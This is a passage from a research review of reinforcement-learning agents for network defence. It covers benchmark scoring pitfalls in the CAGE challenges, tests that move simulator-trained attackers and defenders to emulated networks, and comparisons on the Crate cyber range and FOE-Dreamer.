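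Simplifying the reward is not enough. The worst results came from an equally simple reward that deducted a point only when the attacker held every node. As a defender improves, it rarely receives that penalty and has little left to learn from. Bates and colleagues also acknowledge that their preferred rewards work partly because each episode starts on a clean or nearly clean network. An organisation that deployed a defender after an intruder was already established in its network would lose that advantage.

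Defenders' actions can reveal more about a reward than their scores do. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recorded the true state of every host during runs of two CAGE 2 entries, CardiffUni (first place) and Mindrake (third place). They could not reproduce the official scores exactly, but their results were broadly consistent with the official ones.

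About 56% of CardiffUni's actions were Removes, but only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a host where the attacker had ordinary user rights, the one situation in which Remove works. The scoring did not discourage this, because CAGE 2 does not penalise Remove. On a real network, a policy that acted this way would constantly end processes on healthy machines, including some that people were using.

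Both defenders also seemed too quick to restore. Between 65% and 70% of their Restores were on hosts where the attacker had only ordinary rights, and Claypoole and colleagues conclude that Remove would have worked just as well without the penalty. That may be too harsh, because under CAGE 2's rules for conflicting actions, an attacker who tries to become administrator in the same step defeats Remove but not Restore. The defenders may have learned that rule correctly, in which case whether their habit is sensible depends on whether the rule is.

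The attackers were not very capable. Around 40% of their scans for services targeted hosts they had already scanned, and 40% to 45% of their attempts to gain administrator rights were on hosts where they already had them. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the break-ins that would have given the attacker administrator rights immediately. But these attackers do not learn from a failed attack and tend to repeat it against the same service, so a more observant intruder would probably lose less time to decoys.

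### The attacker and the order of play

Every score also depends on the opponent. Rice and colleagues wrote a more damaging attacker for CAGE 4, called Wrecker, which can take the same actions as the standard attacker but chooses among them differently. After scanning a host in a subnet it has not yet explored, Wrecker tries to break in 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard attacker. It also pursues administrator rights more consistently and keeps returning to hosts it already controls to disrupt them.

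KEEP's score fell from −187.32 against the standard attacker to −1,115.65 against Wrecker, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76. Both lost about six times as many points, although H-MARL Expert stayed ahead. Against eight attackers designed by a different research group, KEEP scored between −98.52 and −205.66, and it did better against seven of them than against the standard attacker. A single leaderboard score is therefore a poor guide to how much damage to expect, even within the same simulated network.

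In MiniCAGE, McFadden and colleagues tested defenders against an attacker they had not trained with. A defender trained against the direct attacker, B-line, averaged −19.0 against it but −104.1 against the more thorough Meander. A defender trained against both averaged −40.2 against B-line and −79.2 against Meander. Against a mixture of the two attackers, the defender trained on both scored −60.2 and the one trained only on B-line scored −61.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

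They also changed which side moved first within each step. These are the average scores, where 0 is the best possible:

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Mixed | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

A defender that had always moved first in training lost more than four times as many points when it had to move second, so it had learned to depend on the turn order, an artefact of the simulator. A defender that had trained moving second lost little when the order changed.

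Published accounts of CAGE 2 disagree about whether the attacker or the defender acts first. Bates and colleagues say the attacker does in the standard order, whereas McFadden and colleagues and Claypoole and colleagues say the defender does. Someone who rebuilt the challenge from the wrong description could get very different results from the same policy.

### What a paper should report with a score

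Rice and colleagues examined five sets of published CAGE 4 comparisons, including the leaderboard, and found that none gave enough information to make its numbers comparable with others. They ask anyone who publishes a score to state five things:

- **The defender.** Identify the exact saved policy and code version, and say whether it is the original or a retrained copy.
- **The sampling.** State how the policy picks its actions, which random seeds the test used, how many episodes it ran and what the reported spread measures.
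- **The criterion and scenario.** Explain what the score counts, by what rule and on which version of the network.
- **The attacker.** Name it, and limit every claim to it.
- **The counting.** Say whether action counts refer to orders or to completed actions, and report how many Restores the defender ordered and how many ran.

The third item matters because the same term can refer to different measurements. Some papers report a defender's "recovery precision", the share of its recovery actions that were correct. If a Restore counts as correct only when an attacker was on the host just before it finished, 45.6% of KEEP's Restores are correct. If it counts whenever an earlier alert named the host, the figure is 71.6%, partly because simulated users cause false alerts. Another paper gives 61% for KEEP's recovery actions and 71% for its own defender without explaining what it counted. The researchers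 themselves first made the mistake of checking each host just after the Restore had cleaned it, which made almost every successful Restore look wrong.

Their audit has limits, most of which they state. It covers one simulator and two learned defenders. Its supervisor was a script, so it provides no direct evidence about human supervisors. They also did not test a defender that relies only on the observation described in the rules, which is the type most likely to give orders while busy. Their measurements of KEEP and H-MARL Expert vary slightly different sources of randomness, so the two defenders' variance shares are not strictly comparable.

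### What a shared benchmark is still good for

Large differences in score are still informative. A defender that does nothing in CAGE 4 averages −6,592.68 against the standard attacker, and neither random variation nor the penalty for Restores could explain the gap between that score and KEEP's −187.32. A benchmark can therefore rule out bad defenders before anyone spends weeks testing them on real software. Its points can't be converted into hours of lost work or numbers of stolen records, because the designers chose how many points each outcome is worth.

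Benchmarks are also useful for controlled experiments. Researchers can replay the same starting networks, change one thing and measure the effect, as these studies did with the busy check, the reward and the order of play. Such an experiment can show that a policy is fragile, but a good result is weaker evidence that it is robust, because a different change might still make it fail.

Public code lets outsiders find faults, but fixing them can make scores harder to compare. When someone reported in 2024 that CAGE 4 tracked the points for Restores inconsistently, the maintainers replied that they would probably leave the code alone, because a change would make it impossible to compare defenders after the challenge. They could instead release a corrected version under a new number and rerun the old defenders on it, but only the teams that built the four highest-placed entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard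 could rerun those entries.

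## Does a policy trained in one simulator work in an emulator or another simulator?

A policy that scores well in its simulator may have learned the simulator's quirks instead of how to attack or defend a network. Researchers can check for this by running the policy in a different environment without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. Policies have often kept working when moved from a simulator to an emulated network. However, most of those policies were attackers, and the most consistent successes came on the same emulated network that had supplied the simulator's data. Results have been mixed when researchers moved attackers between simulators built by different teams.

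### Simulators written by hand

Standen and colleagues ran the best-known test when they introduced CybORG in 2021. They trained an attacker on a scenario with no defender and three hosts: the attacker's own machine, a Linux gateway and a Windows server. The attacker had to gain full system rights on the Windows server. It had eight actions, such as scanning for open ports, guessing passwords and routing its traffic through a machine it already controlled.

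Reaching the goal took at least seven steps. Each attacker trained for up to 2,500 attempts of at most 20 steps, and training stopped once the attacker reached the goal within ten steps. Every attacker met this standard. The researchers then ran 21 of them ten times each in the emulator.

Of the 210 runs, 139 (66%) succeeded. Almost half of the attackers succeeded every time, and four never did. Those four account for 40 of the 71 failures, and the other 17 attackers succeeded in 82% of their runs.

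Exploits sometimes fail by chance, which may explain the occasional failures. Standen and colleagues took the consistent failures as a sign that the simulator needed improvement. In one failed run, the attacker never routed its traffic around the firewall, although it had met the same standard in the simulator as the other attackers. Standen and colleagues think its policy probably relied on an artefact in the simulator's observations.

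Runs of the same policy tend to succeed or fail together, so the 210 runs are less informative than 210 independent runs, which would give a margin of error of about 6 points either side of 66%. Counting each policy as one data point widens the margin to at least 17 points, assuming "almost half" means nine or ten attackers.

The test behind the 66% figure involved no defenders, although the figure often comes up in discussions of automated defence. The confusion is understandable because CybORG is now best known for training defenders, and *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review, describes it as designed specifically for that purpose. The result may not carry over to defenders, because an attacker usually learns quickly whether an exploit worked, whereas a defender has to interpret alerts without knowing whether there is an intruder. Outside teams cannot repeat the test with defenders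 because CybORG's emulator is closed, and its developers have stopped work on it, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024).

Janisch and colleagues also trained an attacker in NASimEmu's simulator and ran it successfully in the matching emulator. They concluded that the simulator is realistic, which seems too strong because the emulator shares some of the simulator's simplifications. For example, an exploit in the simulator always works if the matching service is running. On a real network somebody may have patched the service, but the emulator's virtual machines come from deliberately vulnerable disk images. NASimEmu's firewalls also block either all traffic between two subnets or none, whereas real firewalls often block only certain ports.

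A third pair of hand-written environments, CAESAR, covers defenders as well as attackers. *AI vs. AI*, a poster by Miles from the British consultancy Frazer-Nash, describes a defender that acts through the security software Elastic and an attacker that uses Cobalt Strike, a commercial toolkit for imitating intruders. The language model GPT-4 wrote 80 training networks, averaging 24 computers each. The more of these networks the defenders trained on, the better they did on networks they had not seen. Miles reports a first successful transfer from the simulator to the emulator, with training more than 1,000 times faster than on a real system. The poster gives no success rate or number of runs, and it does not specify whether the transferred agents were attackers, defenders or both.

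### Simulators built from an emulator's logs

A simulator can also be generated from data rather than written by hand, as Defence Research and Development Canada did with CyGIL. Li and colleagues used an emulated network of nine hosts in four subnets. The attacker starts on a machine already compromised by phishing and tries to take over the domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole Windows network. The attacker has 16 kinds of action, or several hundred actions when each choice of target and other settings is counted separately.

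At each step, the emulator logs the attacker's action a, what the attacker observed beforehand, o, and what it observed afterwards, o′. The simulator's probabilities come from counting these records:

P(o′ | o, a) = N(o, a, o′) / N(o, a)

where N(o, a) is the number of times the attacker took action a after observing o, and N(o, a, o′) is the number of those times that led to o′. Suppose the attacker tried to log in to a server 20 times from the same position and succeeded 15 times. The simulator would then let that action succeed 75% of the time, and nobody would have to work out why the other five attempts failed. A simulator of this kind contains no hosts, firewalls or passwords. It is a record of what the attacker saw after each action.

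Ten days of random play were not enough because the log has to cover the right parts of the network. When an attacker in training tries an action that the log does not contain, the simulator returns the most likely observation. For an attacker, this usually means nothing changes, because most untried actions would fail. Li and colleagues point out that this assumption does not generally hold for defenders. Even a defender that waits will see new alerts as users and intruders continue to act.

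To collect useful data faster, they alternated between the two environments:

1. An attacker trained in the emulator for 35.5 hours, or 113 episodes. By then, episodes had shortened from 80 steps to 24, so the log contained some promising routes.
2. The researchers generated a simulator from the log in a few seconds and trained an attacker in it for 29 minutes. This attacker could join recorded steps into routes that nobody had run from start to finish. It got the attack down to ten steps, but the log did not yet cover enough of the network for it to learn the best route.
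3. The attacker returned to the emulator and trained for about another hour, which added eight episodes to the log.
4. The researchers generated a new simulator and trained a fresh attacker in it for four minutes. This one learned the best sequence of actions.

The whole process took about 37 hours, compared with 7 to 20 days for training entirely in the emulator. The final attacker carried out the best sequence in all 50 test runs on the emulated network. In *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) report similar success with a log of 157,000 steps. They trained attackers with three algorithms, and all carried out the best sequence in more than 50 test episodes.

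These results are convincing, but the test was narrow. The test network had the same hosts, starting point and goal as the network that supplied the data, and the attackers used the same tools. Much of the log also came from attackers that were already learning to reach that goal. The results therefore show that the log contained the steps of a good route and that training could combine them. If an administrator added a server or changed a password, the attacker might observe something that wasn't in the log, and its training would have done little to prepare it to respond. A test on a second emulated network would show whether the attacker had learned anything more general.

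Even on the original network, attackers that performed well in the emulator sometimes had erratic scores in the simulator. This happened because the log included crashes and resets of virtual machines, which occurred more often in the simulator than they would on the network. Li and colleagues therefore advise testing policies in the emulator as well as the simulator.

Extending the method to defenders would be harder, because the simulator predicts the next observation from the current one alone. An attacker's observation includes what it has already discovered, so the current observation may be enough. A defender might see the same alerts whether an intruder has just arrived or is about to copy a database, even though what happens next would be very different. *CyGIL* listed defenders as planned work in 2021, but both 2023 papers report results only for attackers.

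### A defender fitted to measured alerts

*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) included the hidden intruder in its model and reduced the defender's job to deciding when to act. Acting too early interrupts the service needlessly, while acting too late gives the intruder time to break into more servers. The method later became the basis of KTH's platform, CSLE.

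The emulated network has 31 components, including a public gateway, application servers and the Snort intrusion detection system. Simulated clients use the servers throughout. Every 30 seconds, the defender either continues without acting or takes the next of three measures, called "stops" in the model. The first revokes all user certificates, the second blocks addresses that Snort has flagged, and the third blocks all incoming traffic.

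The model has two main states, intrusion and no intrusion. At each step there is a 1% chance that an intrusion begins, so the average wait is 50 minutes. The defender sees the number of severe alerts, lesser warnings and login attempts in the last step. From these it updates b, its estimate of the probability that an intrusion is under way:

b′ = f(o | intrusion) × b⁻ / [f(o | intrusion) × b⁻ + f(o | no intrusion) × (1 − b⁻)]

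Here b⁻ = b + 0.01(1 − b), which allows for an intrusion that began during the step, and f is the probability of seeing the counts o in each state.

For example, suppose the defender puts the chance of an intrusion at 5% and then sees counts five times as likely during an intrusion as at other times. Its estimate rises to 24%, then to 62% after a second step with equally suspicious counts and 89% after a third.

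Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy is to take each measure when b passes that measure's threshold, provided that higher counts are consistently stronger evidence of an intrusion. The threshold never falls from one measure to the next, so blocking all traffic requires at least as much certainty as revoking certificates. Training therefore has to find at most three thresholds. The algorithm plays one episode with the thresholds shifted slightly in a random direction and another with them shifted the opposite way, then moves them towards whichever shift did better.

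The defender earns a point for each step in which it keeps the service running, loses up to 10 points for each step of an intrusion, and gains a bonus for measures it takes during an intrusion. To estimate f, the researchers recorded 21,000 steps on the emulated network, or about 175 hours. They then trained separate defenders in simulation against three scripted attackers. The novice scans noisily and guesses passwords, and the defender can stop it with one measure. The experienced attacker is quieter, and stopping it takes two measures. The expert uses only software flaws, and stopping it takes all three measures.

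For each attacker, Hammar and Stadler did five training runs of 10,000 episodes, each taking about four hours. Every evaluation used 500 episodes in the simulator and five on the emulated network. Their graphs show that the defenders did somewhat better in the simulator, but the two sets of results were close. The defenders prevented nearly all intrusions, seldom acted before one had started, and did almost as well as an ideal defender that knew exactly when the intrusion began. They also clearly beat Snort's own automatic blocking and a rule that acts on any alert. They acted too early more often against the two quieter attackers, whose alerts looked much like those from normal traffic.

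This is good evidence that a defender can move from a simulator to real software without retraining. But it has the same limitation as CyGIL, because the network that supplied the alert counts also hosted the test. Each defender also faced the attacker it had trained against, and that attacker followed a fixed sequence of attacks. Five emulated episodes is also a small sample, since even five successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, although the repeated evaluations and five training runs add some confidence.

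The defender also chose only when to act, because the order of the measures was fixed. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes this study, adds later papers on more varied attackers and on choosing which measure to take.

### How accurate does the fitted model need to be?

*CSLE*, a 2026 paper by Hammar, applies the same method to six learning problems. The defenders' tasks include blocking suspicious traffic, moving servers between network zones and deciding which copies of a web service to rebuild. In three of the problems, the attacker adapts to the defender. Hammar again found that the defenders did only slightly worse on the emulated networks than in simulation. He did not test the defenders on a production network, for safety and operational reasons.

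Hammar also derives a limit on how far a policy's expected return in the simulator can be from its return on the real system:

maximum error = αγβ / (1 − γ)²

α is the largest total error in the simulator's next-state probabilities for any state and pair of actions. β is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and γ is the discount factor.

This limit is very loose when γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments. If β is 10 and α is only 0.01, the maximum error is 990 points, although every policy's score in such a model must lie between −1,000 and 1,000. The limit therefore provides almost no useful guarantee, even for a very accurate simulator. Hammar describes it as a conservative worst case.

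Hammar got a more encouraging result by setting the attacker's chance of compromising the system to 1% on the emulated network, then training defenders in simulators that assumed other values. Small errors in this probability noticeably changed the score the simulator predicted but made little difference to how well the defenders did on the emulated network. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough for training but too inaccurate for predicting performance. The experiment changed only one probability, though, and defenders trained in a simulator that leaves out a whole type of attack might do much worse.

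### From one simulator to another

Testing a policy in a second simulator takes fewer resources than testing it on virtual machines, and it can show whether the policy depends on one team's design choices. But simulators represent networks differently, so a policy trained in Cyberwheel cannot process NetSecGame's observations or issue its commands.

Saika and colleagues built a translator for attackers based on the stages of an attack that the simulators have in common, such as discovery and exploitation. In some tests they added an encoder, a small neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators hard to tell apart. They trained attackers in Cyberwheel and tested them in NetSecGame without retraining, over 500 episodes for each of three random seeds:

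| Attacker | Win rate in Cyberwheel | Win rate in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not given | 0.2% |
| No translator | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

With the translator, an almost perfect attacker lost more than half of its win rate when it moved to the other simulator, though it still did far better than chance. Saika and colleagues emphasise that the encoder cut the gap between the two simulators from 51.7 points to 15.3. But the gap shrank because the attacker became much worse in Cyberwheel, while its results in NetSecGame barely changed. A small gap is therefore a poor measure of successful transfer unless the policy also performs well.

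The encoder was essential for CyberBattleSim, which differs more from Cyberwheel. With the translator alone, the attacker won none of its 20 episodes and captured no machines. The same position in its input list meant different things in the two simulators, so the attacker mostly did nothing. With the encoder, it won all 20 episodes. The test used only one layout, a chain of machines, and Saika and colleagues plan to try networks where the attacker has to choose between routes.

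The paper leaves full results on emulated networks to future work. It instead reports how closely the transferred attackers' mix of actions matched that of an attacker evaluated on NASim's emulator, using a measure that is 0 when two mixes are identical. The figure was 0.087 for the attacker from Cyberwheel and 0.085 for one from NetSecGame, compared with 0.111 for the Cyberwheel attacker before transfer. These figures do not show that the transferred attackers would succeed, because an attacker could use the right proportions of scans and exploits in the wrong order.

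Defender policies may be harder to move between simulators than attacker policies. Most simulators break an attack into similar stages, which helps in translating attacks from one to another, but they differ widely in the alerts a defender sees, the responses it can choose and the penalties for disrupting users.

### Which results concern defenders?

| Study | Side trained | Trained in | Tested in | Result |
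|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standen and colleagues | Attacker | CybORG simulator | CybORG emulator, three hosts | 139 of 210 runs succeeded (66%) |
| Janisch and colleagues | Attacker | NASimEmu simulator | NASimEmu emulator | Successful transfer |
| Miles | Both | CAESAR simulator | CAESAR emulator | Successful transfer; side and success rate not given |
| Li and colleagues | Attacker | Simulator generated from CyGIL's logs | The emulated network that supplied the logs | 50 of 50 runs succeeded |
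| Hammar and Stadler | Defender | Simulator fitted to measured alerts | The emulated network that supplied the alerts | Nearly all intrusions prevented; slightly worse than in simulation |
| *CSLE* | Defender | Simulators fitted to measurements | The emulated networks that supplied the measurements | Slightly worse than in simulation |
| Saika and colleagues | Attacker | Cyberwheel | NetSecGame | Win rate fell from 99.1% to 47.4% |
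| Saika and colleagues | Attacker | Cyberwheel | CyberBattleSim | 0 of 20 wins without the encoder, 20 of 20 with it |

Only *CSLE*, Hammar and Stadler's study, and Le and Stadler's work on water tanks give measured results for defenders. The water-tank work used the same method as the other two on an emulated industrial network. In all three, the simulator's data came from the same network used for testing.

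Such tests are rare partly because they take a lot of effort. *The MAL Simulator* describes a proper evaluation in an emulated network as "a major work in itself, without much precedent", and leaves it for a separate study. A more demanding test would use a network excluded from training. Nyberg and colleagues had built only one network on their cyber range, so they trained their defenders in a simulator partly to keep that network for testing how well they generalise.

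## How do learned defenders perform on networks that run real software?

On emulated networks, learned defenders have scored better than simple hand-written rules but have not matched experienced people. In the largest test so far, the best learned defender sometimes did worse than no defender at all, mainly because it shut down healthy machines after false alerts. Training a defender inside the emulated network avoids the simulator's errors but severely limits how much it can practise. British and American defence programmes have moved trained defenders closer to real equipment but have published few measurements.

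### The test on Crate

Nyberg and colleagues built a 37-machine network on the Swedish cyber range Crate. It imitates an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries. It has separate subnets for staff computers, internal servers, servers open to outside traffic, and monitoring equipment that neither side can touch. Most of the machines run Windows. The network also has simulated staff and a simulated administrator, who occasionally connects to machines and runs commands with remote-control tools that intruders also use.

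The attacker is Lore, a program that chooses its next attack using machine learning and hand-written rules. In its "Guided" configuration, it ignores every machine off the fastest path to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" configuration, it picks targets more randomly and can use more kinds of attack.

Nyberg and colleagues trained two policies in the simulator described in *The MAL Simulator*, varying the network's layout and the attacker's strategy and starting point between episodes. One policy trained with perfect alerts and the other with noisy ones, where each type of attack step had a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of going unnoticed. The researchers compared both policies with a simple rule that shuts down or blocks any host named in an alert, and with doing nothing.

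The simulator tells a policy directly which steps the attacker has taken, such as guessing a password on a particular host. A real network only produces logs, so the researchers wrote a translator that works as follows:

1. Wazuh, a security monitoring tool, collects logs from the hosts and raises an alert when an entry matches one of its rules. These include its default rules and 586 from a public collection called Sigma.
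2. Every 30 seconds, the translator fetches the new alerts and looks them up in a table that links Wazuh's rules to 11 types of attack step.
3. Each match adds a fact to a database, for example that someone has tried to exploit a vulnerability on the file server. The database also lists the hosts, their connections and their importance, and it keeps past events.
4. The policy reads the database and chooses to power off a host, block its traffic to other subnets, or wait. Wazuh carries out the command.

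The researchers made the table by hand after recording a week of logs with Lore and the simulated staff active. They mapped most of the alerts to an attack step, regardless of who caused them. This reduces missed attacks but increases false alerts. For example, an administrator's remote session and an intruder's can be recorded as the same fact in the database.

### What each outcome costs

An outside party rated each type of host from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). At each time step, the defender's loss is

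loss = Σ (C + I) over compromised hosts + Σ A over hosts powered off + Σ A/2 over hosts blocked

A host counts as compromised once Lore can run commands on it with elevated rights. The payroll server is rated 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability, so the defender loses 7 points per step if the attacker controls the server, 5 if the defender powers it off and 2.5 if the defender blocks it. Staff computers have the same ratings.

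A two-hour episode has 240 steps of 30 seconds. A defender that powers off one healthy staff computer at the start and leaves it off loses 5 points per step, or 1,200 points in total. With nobody defending, the Guided attacker causes a loss of about 2,900 points per episode, so three such mistakes would lose more points than the attack.

### The scores

The researchers ran 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. Before each one they restored the network from a snapshot and gave it half an hour to settle. Five people with experience of log analysis also did the job, using Wazuh's dashboard and a web form that offered the same two commands. Three of them faced the Guided attacker and two the Exploratory one, always with simulated staff active. These are the average scores, where 0 is the best possible:

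| Defender | Guided, no staff | Guided, with staff | Exploratory, no staff | Exploratory, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,904 | −2,883 | −11,020 | −10,875 |
| Simple rule | −4,721 | −9,525 | −11,586 | −12,157 |
| Policy trained with perfect alerts | −6,307 | −13,205 | −12,422 | −14,270 |
| Policy trained with noise | −3,214 | −5,812 | −7,779 | −8,597 |
| Human operators | – | −2,956 | – | −2,875 |

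The policy trained with perfect alerts did worse than the simple rule in all four conditions. In its simulator, an alert always meant that the attacker had taken the corresponding step, so the policy did not learn to allow for false alerts. It also reacted to alerts on neighbouring hosts, which the rule ignored. The policy waited only 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the rule and 94% for the policy trained with noise.

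Training with 1% noise was enough for the second policy to beat the rule in every condition. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can outperform a crude rule on real software, especially against the Guided attacker, where the gaps are large and the scores vary little. However, the rule is a weak baseline because it doesn't account for the downsides of acting.

The comparison with doing nothing is less favourable. Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender, with or without staff. Against the Exploratory attacker, the policy trained with noise beat doing nothing by 3,241 points without staff and 2,278 with staff, but its results varied enormously. If the researchers divided its episodes evenly, each of its averages comes from seven or eight episodes, and the standard error is roughly 2,100 points without staff and 1,700 with staff. Neither lead would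 be reliable on its own, and the two together are borderline evidence that the policy is better than doing nothing.

### False alerts and the price of availability

Splitting the losses shows where the points went. With simulated staff active, the averages were:

| Defender | Guided: attack cost | Guided: defence cost | Exploratory: attack cost | Exploratory: defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
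| Simple rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Policy trained with perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Policy trained with noise | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| Human operators | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

All the automated defenders were good at stopping the attacker. The policy trained with noise prevented 1,228 points of damage by the Guided attacker, but it lost 4,157 points through its own actions.

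Much of that cost came from the staff's activity. Without staff, the same policy's defence cost against the Guided attacker was 1,541, so their activity added 2,616 points, almost as much as the cost of the attack when nobody responds. False alerts help explain the increase. The measured false-alert rate was 1.7% without staff and 3.3% with them. Applied to all 11 mapped types over 240 steps, these rates would produce about 45 false alerts per episode without staff and 87 with them, compared with about 26 from the noise in training.

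The noise rate in training was therefore a guess, and it was too low. Hammar and Stadler's defender, by contrast, had trained on measured alert counts. An obvious next experiment would be to retrain the Crate policy with measured rates. The policy might then wait longer before acting, but that would also give the attacker more time.

Staff lowered the automated defenders' scores by only 5% to 14% against the Exploratory attacker, compared with 80% to 109% against the Guided one. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the Exploratory attacker's constant scanning of staff computers already produces alerts similar to those staff cause.

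The ranking also depends on the price of availability. Suppose the organisation multiplied the cost of every compromised host by k and left the other costs alone. If the defenders behaved as before, the policy trained with noise would match doing nothing against the Guided attacker, with staff active, when

2,883k = 1,655k + 4,157

which gives k ≈ 3.4. Without staff, the figure is about 1.25. Nyberg and colleagues say that attack costs would have to be roughly 30% higher for any of their defenders to be worthwhile against this attacker, but that is close only to the result without staff. Against the Exploratory attacker with staff active, k is about 0.71, so the policy would still be worth using if compromises cost almost 30% less.

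Every scored episode included an attacker, which makes the defenders look better than they would in normal use. On most working days there is no attack, but staff still trigger alerts. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security teams in which only 0.01% of alerts were associated with real attacks. A fair estimate of a defender's value would include many hours without an attack, when doing nothing scores exactly 0.

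### What the people did better

Against the Exploratory attacker, the two human operators lost about a third as many points as the best policy. They stopped more of the attack and caused far less disruption. The three operators who faced the Guided attacker scored −2,372, −2,999 and −3,497, so only one scored better than doing nothing would have. This attacker seems to have done so little damage that most responses, whether chosen by a human or a policy, lost more points than they saved.

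Five people are too few for a precise comparison. They also had better information, because the dashboard let them read the alerts themselves, while the policies received only the 11 types of attack step. Someone who can see which account ran a command, and when, is more likely to recognise an administrator at work. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from the detail that the translator removes rather than from worse decisions by the policies. Researchers could test this by giving people only the database that the policies read.

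### Faults that a simulator would have hidden

Nyberg and colleagues also list the faults that occurred during the experiments. Several would never have appeared in a simulator because they came from connections between systems that nobody had thought to model.

The first version of the blocking command cut a host off from every other subnet, including the one that collected alerts, so a defender that blocked a machine could no longer see what happened there. Commands also sometimes failed because Wazuh's queues were full, but the software treated them as successful. The researchers had planned a third command, for deleting user accounts, but Lore usually took over the administrator account, and deleting that account broke the machine.

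The simulated staff could originally switch computers on, as real staff can. They kept restarting machines that a defender had just powered off, so the researchers took this ability away. This change made the experiment easier to interpret but removed a realistic obstacle for the defender.

Lore also malfunctioned for a number of rounds, and the researchers wrongly credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed only when the do-nothing defender scored very well. From then on, they began each day by running Lore against an undefended network to check that its attacks could still succeed.

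Two mistakes remained throughout the evaluation. First, Lore's starting machine was supposed to run Wazuh but did not, so the defenders could neither see it nor act on it. They could shut the attacker out completely in the simulator, but on Crate the attacker always kept a foothold. Second, the translator never reported attempts to connect to other subnets. Both mistakes probably made the task harder than the one the policies had trained for, and a company installing such a defender could easily make similar ones.

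Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the approach is promising but still far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts, and their results support this.

### Training inside the emulated network

A defender that trains on the network where it will work has no simulator to be misled by. It learns from the real rate of false alerts and the real delays, at least as far as the emulation reproduces them. The difficulty is getting enough practice. FOE-Dreamer, the defender that Du and Kiekintveld trained on their eight-machine network, gets most of its practice from a world model, which is a neural network that learns to predict what the defender will observe next and what reward it will receive. Training repeats four steps:

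1. The current policy plays one episode on each of eight copies of the network, and the system records what happened.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the world model to predict the recorded observations and rewards more accurately.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the policy plays on inside the world model for 30 imagined steps, which represent two and a half minutes on the network.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy towards the actions that led to higher predicted rewards.

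Only the first step uses the emulated network.

A simple world model would have trouble with cause and effect. Suppose alerts rise on the time server just after the defender isolates the web server, while an administrator happens to be logging in. The model might wrongly learn that isolating one server raises alerts on the other. FOE-Dreamer therefore divides its internal summary of the network into three parts:

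- z, for changes that the defender can cause, is predicted from the previous summary and the defender's last action: p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- u, for the activity of users, is predicted from its own past alone: p(uₜ | uₜ₋₁).
- τ, for the attacker's behaviour, is computed from the last ten pairs of observations and defensive actions.

The defender's action a appears in the formula for z but not in the one for u, which discourages the model from attributing users' activity to the defender. This assumes that the defender's actions don't affect user activity, which is not quite true, as Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge, because isolating a host ends its users' sessions. The separation still worked fairly well. A linear formula could explain 72% to 79% of the variation in user activity using u, but only 14% to 18% using z. The defender's action could be identified from z 71% of the time, compared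 with 21% from u and 17% by guessing.

The part of FOE-Dreamer that models the attacker learned to predict the attacker's true actions and targets, which the testbed supplied during training. A real network could not provide this information. The finished policy does not need it, but an organisation training FOE-Dreamer on its own network would have to launch the attacks itself to obtain it.

These are the average losses per episode after three days of training, over five training runs for each learned defender. The cautious attacker retreats at any sign of a decoy, while the bold one tends to press on:

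| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| World model without the three-way division | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| Does nothing | 178 | 285 |

Rainbow and IQN are standard algorithms that learn without a world model. FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow, the better of the two, after the same training time. Slightly less than half of that improvement came from using a world model at all, and the rest came from the division into three parts. The comparison is slightly uneven because Rainbow and IQN did not receive the attacker's true actions during training.

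Doing nothing was the worst choice on this network, worse even than acting at random, which was not the case on Crate against the Guided attacker. The two networks have different attackers, but the scoring must also differ, since random isolations and reboots can only beat inaction if the penalty for disruption is small compared with the damage they prevent. FOE-Dreamer's results are therefore good evidence that it learns faster than the alternatives, but weaker evidence that its disruptions would be acceptable to an organisation that values availability as highly as the one on Crate.

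Du and Kiekintveld also describe recurring failures, although they have not yet counted how often each occurs. Against the bold attacker, the policy sometimes used all its decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to another host. Against the cautious one, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting hosts before it had identified which attacker it faced, disrupting users each time. When an attacker rewrites a script that a server runs at intervals, no alert appears until the script next runs, so a policy that relies only on alerts cannot respond sooner.

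### How much practice fits into three days

The policies on Crate trained for two million steps. At 30 seconds each, those steps would take

2,000,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000,000 seconds ≈ 694 days

on one copy of the network. Allowing half an hour for the network to settle before each two-hour episode raises the total to about 868 days.

Du and Kiekintveld's defender acts every five seconds, so three days on one copy of their network allow at most

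3 × 86,400 / 5 = 51,840 steps.

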